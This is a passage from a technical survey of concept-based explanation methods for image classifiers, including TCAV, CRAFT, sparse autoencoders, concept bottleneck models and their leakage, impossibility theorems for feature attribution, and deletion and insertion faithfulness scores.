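A CAV's label is also only the name the user gave to the examples. When Kim and colleagues built a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because executives often wear pinstriped suits. Nicolson and colleagues show that a CAV can mix several concepts and that its meaning depends on the probe dataset, including the negative examples. Users can partly address this by training a relative CAV, which uses examples of related concepts in place of random pictures. Training "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" gives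 a direction for what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

TCAV is useful to a developer who already suspects that a model relies on a particular concept. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used classifier. They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This may explain why the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the results wanted to reduce the influence of these aneurysms on grade 1.

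### Discovered concepts: clusters and factors

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that removes this requirement. ACE cuts about 50 pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, so that some segments show textures and others show whole objects. It then enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network, and clusters the activations with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of several centres. After discarding outliers, ACE treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

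In a classifier of everyday photographs, ACE found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. A developer may not think to test for this kind of correlation. ACE could still miss a rare shortcut, because it discards image segments that resemble few others.

Clustering also assigns each segment to a single concept. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces clustering with matrix factorisation in a method called ICE. ICE represents the activations at each image location as a sum of a few concept vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that measures how strongly the concept is present. With non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), no coefficient or vector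 entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. For example, if "dirt" is the vector (2, 0, 1) and "trousers" is (0, 1, 1), the activations (4, 1, 3) are 2 × dirt + 1 × trousers.

This sum can be computed in reverse, from coefficients back to activations, which is why the method is called invertible. A developer can pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network to measure how much the explanation leaves out. With 30 or more concepts per class, classifying with the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

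*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of images. It averages the activations over each crop, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as one concept. It chooses the images by the network's prediction, not the correct label, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts resembled dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people shovelling. A heatmap could have highlighted the astronaut's legs, but not shown that the network's activations there resembled those for ski trousers.

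If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the parts. This produces narrower concepts. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original concept or with the narrower one. Experts and non-experts both chose the narrower one about three-quarters of the time.

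These methods have a common form. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write it as

A ≈ U Vᵀ,

where A holds the activations, V the concept vectors and U the coefficients. K-means allows one concept per activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular, and NMF forbids negative numbers. On the last layer of ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When they extracted the concepts again from different subsets of the images, PCA's vectors changed the most (0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means). NMF is therefore a reasonable compromise, although a developer who needs repeatable concepts might prefer clusters.

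A concept can help to rebuild the activations without affecting the prediction. Grass may be prominent in the activations for a picture of a St Bernard even if the network doesn't need it to recognise the dog. Every method therefore needs a separate importance score, and Fel and colleagues compute one for each image as well as for each class. In their "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. The peel also explained why the network classified an orange as a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

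### ConceptSHAP: whether the concepts are enough

Ten important concepts may still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They reduce each input to its concept scores, train a small network to turn these back into activations, and run the original network from there. The completeness of a set of concepts is

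η = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full network − chance accuracy).

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve everything the network needs to match its original accuracy. If the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on features that are hard to name.

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide η among the concepts. It can credit concepts that TCAV misses. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present independently half the time. Neither concept alone predicts the output better than chance, so each has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP therefore gives each concept a value of 1/2.

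The smooth function c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ has the same outputs. Its derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is positive for inputs with only the first concept and negative for inputs with only the second. If the class contains equal numbers of these two kinds of input, the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually extract at most a few dozen concepts from one class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much larger dictionary, often with more features than the layer has activations. Its encoder turns the activations into feature coefficients, and its dictionary of directions turns the coefficients back into activations. A sparsity rule, such as keeping only the K largest coefficients, forces the SAE to describe each input with few features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and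 Franchi, 2025) treats SAEs as another case of the same factorisation.

Different features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so good reconstruction does not establish that the features are the right ones. For example, a dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) exactly with one feature, while a dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them exactly with two. Rocchi and colleagues report that, in practice, small changes to the sparsity, the dictionary size or the random starting values can produce very different features with similar error. Some automatic interpretability scores do not help identify the right features either, because even random dictionaries can score about as well.

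One proposed test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) compares its features with concepts that people have labelled. For each labelled concept, the test is whether a few SAE features, added together with non-negative weights, can reproduce the concept's direction. An SAE that fails for concepts the network is known to represent is suspect. Passing is weaker evidence, because people chose the reference concepts and an SAE should also find others.

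### How a discovered concept gets its name

An algorithm returns a vector, and a person or another model has to name it. The usual procedure is to display the crops with the highest coefficients and describe what they have in common. Names such as "dirt" and "ski trousers" are interpretations reached this way.

People agree more on which pictures belong together than on what to call them. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants five image segments from an ACE concept and one intruder. The participants identified the intruder 99% of the time, slightly more often than with concepts labelled by hand. When they had to describe a concept in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A developer would need different tests for these two descriptions, for example hiding the faces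 but leaving the bodies. Zhang and colleagues also had participants label each concept in one or two words, and measured interpretability by how consistent the labels were.

Researchers can often link an SAE feature in a language model directly to words. They cannot do this for vision models, so Rocchi and colleagues regard human annotation as the standard way to interpret features in those models. Several tools automate this task for individual neurons by describing the image regions that activate them most, but these descriptions do not establish that a neuron affects the prediction.

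In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) reverse the order by naming the concepts first. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To locate each concept in an image, they use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They draw a small red circle at each position in turn and record CLIP's score for the phrase. They use these scores as fixed coefficients in the factorisation and learn only the concept vectors that best rebuild the classifier's activations. To explain a new image, they keep the vectors and estimate new coefficients from the classifier's activations.

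The names are then more consistent across images. "Maple neck" highlights the neck of every electric guitar shown, while the leading unnamed factor from an earlier method highlights a different region each time. The method does not change the classifier. However, it can only find concepts that the language model proposed, so a hospital tag would have no name unless "metal tag" was in the vocabulary. The vector for "pointy ears" may also absorb anything else the classifier represents at the same positions. The percentage beside each name is the concept's share of the rebuilt activations. This share can be large even when the concept does not affect the class, as with the grass behind the St Bernard. Akash and colleagues test the effect on the class separately, by inserting and removing concepts.

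### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can avoid the naming problem by choosing the concepts before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train one part of a network, g, to predict labelled concepts from an image, and another part, f, to predict the label from those concepts alone, so the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). For 36,369 knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (the CUB dataset), the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

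They compared three ways of training:

- Independent training fits g and f separately, and f learns from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first, and f learns from g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets the importance of the concepts.

On the X-rays, the jointly trained network had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary one (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for joint, 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent training. The average concept error on the birds was between 3.1% and 3.4% for these three methods, and 9.3% for linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's activations, as for a CAV. A network not trained to represent a concept may not represent it clearly enough for TCAV to find.

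The main attraction is that a user can intervene on a predicted concept. Suppose f computes severity as 2 × bone spur + narrowing, and g predicts 0.9 for bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, giving a severity of 2.0. If a radiologist recognises the supposed spur as an artefact and sets its value to 0, the severity falls to 0.2. The same calculation shows what the model would have predicted without the spur, but not what would happen if a surgeon removed a real one. When Koh and colleagues simulated experts who corrected some of the concept mistakes, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

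Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so later variants get their concepts from other sources. Rocchi and colleagues list versions that use a ready-made bank of concept directions, phrases from a language model, or the dictionary of an SAE. These versions can convert an existing network, but they usually replace its final layers. As Akash and colleagues point out, the explanation then describes the new model and not the one in use, so a developer would have to validate and deploy the new model.

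### Leakage

The bottleneck forces the prediction to pass through the concept scores but does not guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about the label beyond the concepts they name. Suppose grades 2 and 3 of a disease both involve a bone spur, and g outputs 0.81 for grade 2 and 0.93 for grade 3. Both scores mean "spur present", but f can use the difference between them to distinguish the grades. A doctor who sees "bone spur: yes" in both cases would not know why the predictions differ. Joint training encourages leakage because g can reduce the label error by adjusting the scores.

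Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much of the models' accuracy in identifying bird species the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers only on the attributes that people had marked in each photograph, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The comparison is approximate because a single online worker annotated each photograph, and an image may contain finer evidence than yes-or-no attributes can record. Even so, the gap is too large to accept the models' concept explanations without further evidence.

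Part of the problem is how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. To reduce noise, they gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote within that species. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, because a leg may be hidden or a female may have different plumage. A network that predicted only what is visible would therefore score about 82%. The bottleneck models scored about 97%, which is possible only if they infer some attributes from the species. Such a network in effect recognises the species first and then assigns its typical attributes, whereas the bottleneck is meant to make it identify the attributes first and use them to predict the species.

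Concept embedding models, a popular variant, have an additional problem because they represent each concept with a vector as well as a score, and f uses the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the scores that a user sees, because some of the information about the species was only in the vectors.

### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

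A concept score can also be accurate but based on the wrong evidence. In the 2021 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, heatmaps for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour cover the whole bird. Heatmaps are weak evidence, but experiments that hide parts of the image support the same conclusion. Saralajew and colleagues describe one in which hiding the relevant region changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, about the same as hiding an irrelevant one. In another experiment, the scores kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was hidden.

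Saralajew and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing the usual ResNet-50 with a network that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch. Even with this limit, the network still used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail when it was trained on the species-level labels.

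This also undermines intervention. If the score for "curved beak" has come to represent the species, f uses it as evidence of the species rather than the beak's shape. When a user inspects the beak and corrects the score, the new prediction may therefore not reflect the correction.

### Proposed fixes

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to yes or no, which removes the decimals. Independent training has a similar effect because it trains f on the true labels instead of g's scores. Neither is enough on the bird data, where the list of 112 yes-or-no attributes can itself identify the species.

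Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe several more elaborate fixes. Some models add unnamed concepts or a side channel from the image to the label, so that the named scores no longer have to encode extra information. However, the named concepts then no longer explain the whole prediction, and correcting one of them may have little effect. Other models separate the image into independent factors and then match these to concepts, or predict a probability distribution for each concept instead of a single value. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs, and none had all six properties they looked for.

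Models sometimes predict a concept from the wrong part of an image. To address this, researchers have added training objectives that tie each concept to a typical image part, used CLIP to guide the location, or divided the image into parts beforehand. These methods encourage the right location but do not guarantee it, because positions in a deep layer need not correspond to positions in the image. The small-patch network guarantees only that each score comes from a single known patch, which can still be on the wrong part of the bird, and the restriction lowers accuracy considerably.

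Some leakage may be acceptable. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model needs other information to be accurate, and Saralajew and colleagues do not count every gain in accuracy from leakage as a defect. For validation, the developer has to know where the extra information comes from. A direct test is to cover the beak in the image and check whether the "curved beak" score changes.

### Which concept methods avoid gradients

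Some concept-based methods use gradients. TCAV does, and ACE and ICE use TCAV's derivative, so all three can miss a concept whose effect on the class score has levelled off, just as gradient saliency can miss a pixel. Fel and colleagues add that gradients become noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Importance score | Gradients in the score |
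|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Examples from the user | Share of positive derivatives | Yes |
| ACE | Clusters of image segments | TCAV score | Yes |
| ICE | Factorised activations | Average derivative | Yes |
| CRAFT | Factorised activations of crops | Sobol index | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors trained to preserve predictions | Shapley share of completeness | No, but training uses them |
| Concept bottleneck model | Labels chosen before training | Change in output after an intervention | No |

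The simplest gradient-free score measures the effect of removing a concept from the activations. In the example of dirt and trousers, setting the coefficient of dirt to 0 changes the activations from (4, 1, 3) to (0, 1, 1). The rest of the network then computes a new class score, and the drop from the original score is the importance of dirt. This is occlusion applied to concepts instead of pixels. CRAFT varies all the coefficients at once, multiplying each by a random number between 0 and 1, and computes the total Sobol index of each concept from the resulting outputs. The 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues also adapts RISE and HSIC to concepts.

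Measuring a concept's importance by gradient or by removal makes little difference at the last layer of many classifiers, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Removing a concept there lowers the score by exactly the concept's coefficient times the score's gradient with respect to that coefficient. In earlier layers, the two methods can disagree. Removing a concept such as dirt may also leave activations unlike any that a real image produces, a problem similar to choosing what to fill in when removing part of an image.

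CRAFT and concept removal both need access to the network's activations. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) describes a measure that needs only the model's outputs and a label for whether each input contains the concept. For a model that outputs +1 or −1, it averages the outputs separately over inputs with and without the concept. Suppose half the radiographs have a hospital tag, and the average output is 0.8 with the tag and −0.6 without it. A person who knew only whether the tag was present could then guess the model's output correctly 85% of the time. The measure could be used on a model available only through a vendor's interface, but it measures only association. A model that based its output on the patient's position instead of the tag would get the same score if the two always occurred together.

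## Mathematical limits of attribution and concept scores

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and TCAV scores have exact definitions, so researchers can prove what a score does and does not imply about a model. These proofs matter for validation because users often read more into a score than its definition supports. For example, a developer who sees a Shapley value near zero for a hospital tag may conclude that the model ignores the tag.

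### What an attribution implies about a model's response

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat such a conclusion as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a short distance from its present value and the others stayed fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same, and the alternative that it changes. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the attribution is larger than 0.1". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

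- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst model.

A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1, so the two numbers add up to 1 for any kind of guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can beat this total if the attribution method is complete and linear:

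specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Completeness requires that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a black image. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. Linearity requires that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties for sufficiently smooth models. SHAP also has both in its common form, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and occlusion do not have both. Occlusion's scores for the two redundant hospital markers, for example, added up to 0 instead of 1.

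An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let x be the brightness of a hospital tag on a scale from −1 to 1, let the image being explained have x₀ = 0, and let the baseline contain every brightness equally often. Any complete method must then give the feature an attribution of f(x₀) minus the mean of f over the baseline.

| Model f(x) | f(0) | Mean of f | Attribution | Output as the tag gets slightly brighter |
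|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + x − 3x² | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| 1 − x − 3x² | 1 | 0 | 1 | Falls |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rises |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |

The output can be rising or falling when the tag's attribution is 1, and the model may still use the tag when its attribution is 0.

The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near x₀ and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They keep the chosen behaviour near x₀, attach a straight line further out, and adjust its slope until the mean gives the right attribution. They can therefore build two models with the same attribution, one satisfying the null hypothesis and the other satisfying the alternative. A rule based only on the attribution rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h.

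The construction needs a continuous feature, a baseline that extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of x₀, and a model class flexible enough to contain these functions, such as neural networks of moderate size.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical models. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time, given a suitable baseline. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They used the attributions to infer whether the output would rise or fall with each feature and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature, and checked the answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients,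 SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was about as good as guessing on images. However, each image feature was a single pixel, and a developer who suspects a hospital tag would ask about a whole region.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then query the model on it. Suppose the output stays at 0 if the model ignores a feature, and otherwise reaches at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input (a Lipschitz limit), it must be above 0 over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. A user who tries n random values and looks for any output above 0 never raises a false alarm, and has a sensitivity of

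1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of landing in the stretch, so five queries detect the response 92% of the time. When ten features vary together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries. These figures assume that the response does not peak at the edge of the range, where the stretch is narrower. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case.

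Testing a specific suspicion therefore takes much less computation than searching exhaustively for an unknown problem. The theorem does not rule out using attribution to find something to test, as with the laterality markers that DeGrave and colleagues swapped after heatmaps highlighted them.

Attributions can still answer some questions. Most methods describe a linear model correctly. A gradient correctly describes how a model responds to very small changes to the input, although how small they must be depends on the model.

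The limit also applies to methods that are not complete and linear. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on other inputs. For tabular data, they prove that a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree is shallow or that the gradient is small and changes slowly.

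A gradient, for example, can predict the effect of a larger change in input only if there is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the slope at x₀ is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit of input, raising x from x₀ by 1 must raise the output by between 1.5 and 2.5. Without such a limit, the output could change by any amount over the same step.

### CAVs in different layers

Concept scores have limits of their own. A developer who computes a TCAV score has to choose a layer, and would like the result to describe the whole network. This would be reasonable if a CAV in one layer had the same effect as the CAV for the same concept in a later layer. Let F be the part of the network that turns the earlier activations a into the later ones, and let u and v be the two CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues call them consistent if

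F(a + u) = F(a) + v

for every a. They prove that, for a differentiable F, this is possible only if

F(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,

where g is periodic, repeating itself with every step u, M is a non-zero matrix and b is a constant.

Differentiating both sides removes the constant v and leaves F′(a + u) = F′(a), so the slope of F repeats with every step u. A repeating slope consists of an average plus fluctuations that cancel out over each step. Integrating the average gives the linear term, and integrating the fluctuations gives the periodic term. For example, with a single activation, F(a) = 2a + sin(2πa) meets the condition for u = 1 and v = 2, because increasing a by 1 raises F by exactly 2.

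The layers of real networks are quite different, and many use ReLU, the function max(0, a). Adding 1 to a raises the output by 1 when a = 2, by 0.5 when a = −0.5 and by 0 when a = −2, so no single v matches the step for every a. A large network could approximate a periodic function plus a linear term, and Nicolson and colleagues do not prove that training never produces one. But the period would have to match the CAV exactly, and ordinary training does nothing to make that happen.

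The theorem allows TCAV scores from different layers to agree, because two CAVs can change the activations in different ways and still push the class score in the same direction, which is all that TCAV counts. In the networks that Nicolson and colleagues tested, the layers usually agreed on the direction but sometimes contradicted one another. A score from one layer is therefore evidence about that layer, and a developer should compute scores for several layers.

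### α-TCAV: replacing the yes-or-no vote

Even within one layer, a TCAV score can change from run to run, because the CAV depends on which random pictures the user drew. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way, because TCAV counts only the sign of each picture's sensitivity. If a concept has no effect on the class score for some picture, its computed sensitivity is noise around zero. More data makes this noise smaller, but its sign remains random.

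Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace this yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. Let S(x) be the sensitivity for picture x, and τ(x) the standard deviation of S(x) when the user redraws the examples and retrains the CAV. The new score is the average over the class of

Φ( κ × S(x) / τ(x) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The number κ sets how sharp the vote is, and a very large κ gives back the original TCAV score.

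In the earlier example with five pictures, the sensitivities were 0.8, −0.2, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.4, and the TCAV score was 0.6. If a new draw of random pictures moved the third value from 0.1 to −0.1, the TCAV score would drop to 0.4. With κ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for every picture, α-TCAV would drop only from 0.57 to 0.49.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings, assuming that the noise in S(x) follows a normal distribution:

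- With κ = 1, each picture's vote is the probability that the concept's true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference for either sign.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s TCAV scores from separate CAVs, which is the procedure that Kim and colleagues recommended. Its variance is never larger, and for a neutral concept it is about a third smaller.

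The second result also holds for the score of a whole class, if the user knows how the CAV varies between draws. The result suggests training one CAV on all the examples instead of dividing them among many CAVs.

Smoothing reduces the coin-toss problem but does not eliminate it. For a neutral concept, the original vote on one picture has a variance of 1/4 for any N. With κ = 1, the vote is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, also for any N, so the variance falls only to 1/12. An irrelevant concept can therefore still produce a single α-TCAV value of 0.9.

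A stable score does not guarantee that the CAV represents the right concept. Schnoor and colleagues tested ten attributes on photographs of ten bird species from the CUB dataset. They compared a direction based on all the photographs with one that gave each species equal weight, which made it less dependent on which species have the attribute. The share of pictures with a positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two. Smoothing hardly changed how the concepts ranked, and it cannot remove this confounding between attribute and species.

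### Completeness guarantees for sets of concepts

Methods such as ICE and CRAFT allow a more positive result, because a developer can measure how far the activations that they rebuild from a few concepts are from the originals. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that this error limits how much of the model's behaviour the concepts can miss. The assumption is again a Lipschitz limit: the rest of the network must not change its output by more than L per unit of change in the activations. Then

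error in the output ≤ L × error in the rebuilt activations,

where both errors are root-mean-square averages over the inputs. If L is 2 and the activations are off by 0.1, the class scores are off by at most 0.2. The concepts are also complete to within this error, meaning that some function of the concept values alone can reproduce the model's outputs at least this closely. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score measured accuracy on the correct labels instead.

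If the class score is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant, the contributions of the individual concepts add up exactly to the score that the rebuilt activations produce. This holds for ICE at the last layer of many classifiers, where removing a concept and using gradients give the same contribution. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the model is linear in the concepts. For earlier layers, Kůr and colleagues prove only that the mismatch is below a limit that grows with the curvature of the remaining network.

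In tests of these limits on a ResNet-50, the actual error in the output was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of the limit one stage earlier. With a non-linear method of rebuilding the activations, the limit for the contributions was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

Because the errors are averages, a good result can also hide a rare failure. If the concepts reproduce the class score perfectly for 999 images and miss it by 3 for one image with a hospital tag, the root-mean-square error is still below 0.1. A complete set of concepts need not be understandable either. Treating every activation as a concept would give perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. Kůr and colleagues note that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

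### Applying a proof to one model

An impossibility theorem covers a whole class of models, so SHAP may still be reliable for a particular pneumonia detector, but a developer cannot tell this from the SHAP values alone. If the value for the hospital tag is near zero, the developer still has to remove the tag and run the model again, or establish that the model is simple enough for the value to be informative.

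The positive guarantees apply to a model only if it meets their assumptions, which can be hard to check. For a class score at the final layer, L is the length of the weight vector, so a developer can calculate it exactly. For a deeper part of the network, multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L, but often one far larger than necessary. Measuring the slope on a sample of images can give too small a value, because the network may be steeper on an image outside the sample.

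None of these theorems shows that a vector represents the concept in its label. A CAV labelled "hospital tag" may instead respond to something that usually appears with tags, and a developer can find out which only by testing it on images in which the two occur separately.

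## Faithfulness scores for heatmaps and concepts

Besides proving theorems, researchers try to measure how faithful particular explanations are. Overlap with a region drawn by a person is an inadequate measure. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted the road would then score lower. They proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, that depend only on the model's outputs. Later comparisons of attribution methods have adopted both.

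### Deletion and insertion

To compute the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

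Take the radiograph with two hospital markers, either of which is enough for an output of 1, and divide it into four equal patches, two of which contain a marker. Suppose a heatmap ranks the two markers first and second. As the patches disappear, the output goes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of

¼ × [ (1 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 + 0 + 0 ] = 0.375.

If a blurred marker provides no evidence, the insertion curve is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, with an area of 0.875. A worse heatmap that ranks one marker first and the other last has the same insertion score, since one marker is enough, but its deletion score rises to 0.875. A map can do well on insertion by finding sufficient evidence, but to do well on deletion it must find all of the evidence. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so neither changes if a map exaggerates the importance of one marker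 over the other.

Novello and colleagues computed both scores on 1,000 photographs. These are some of their results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.124 | 0.497 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 |
| Plain gradients | 0.158 | 0.357 |
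| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 |

RISE beat every gradient method on both scores, but the ranking depends on the network. On EfficientNet, another image classifier, Integrated Gradients had a better deletion score (0.078) than HSIC (0.094) or RISE (0.113).

Novello and colleagues suggest that HSIC scores better on deletion because its maps are sharp, while RISE scores better on insertion because its maps are spread out. Deletion starts from the complete image, where removing the few most important patches lowers the probability fastest. Insertion starts from almost nothing, where adding secondary regions helps raise the probability. This explanation is plausible for classifiers, but it does not fit their own results for an object detector, where HSIC had a worse deletion score than D-RISE (0.088 against 0.074) and a better insertion score (0.658 against 0.634).

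Scores from different papers are not comparable either. For RISE on ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.727, well above the 0.554 in the table. They also found LIME slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion, but LIME comes last in the table. The starting image is one possible reason, since they found that starting from a blurred image raises every method's insertion score.

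### Occlusion against gradient methods in 2026

The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, ten sets of medical images and three networks: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP's image encoder. Its six measures included deletion and insertion, as well as measures of how well a map locates the relevant region and how much it changes when the image changes slightly. Occlusion was the only gradient-free method among the 11 tested. Averaged over all the data, it ranked first on CLIP, third on ResNet-50 and fifth on ViT-Base. SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 and last on ViT-Base.

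Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's success on CLIP to the model's training, which matches pictures with captions instead of separating classes and so may make gradients of a class score less informative. They did not test this explanation, and on ImageNet alone SmoothGrad did better than occlusion on CLIP.

The average ranks hide large disagreements between deletion and insertion scores. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Occlusion did worse than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.248) but better on deletion (0.073), so a developer's choice between the two would depend on which score they used.

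The ranks themselves are also open to doubt. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, so the average in effect counts one measure twice. Occlusion also benefits from a perfect stability score of 0 on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this score to its fixed sliding window, but Occlusion scored 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window. Their supplement also gives Grad-CAM an average ImageNet rank of 4.50 on ResNet-50, while the main paper gives 2.67. The benchmark is stronger evidence that no method is best everywhere than for any particular ranking.

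### Inputs the model never saw

Deletion and insertion have the same fill-in problem as occlusion and RISE. The class probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the altered image looks unnatural. A method that builds its map from masked images may also have an advantage in these tests, because they use masked images too.

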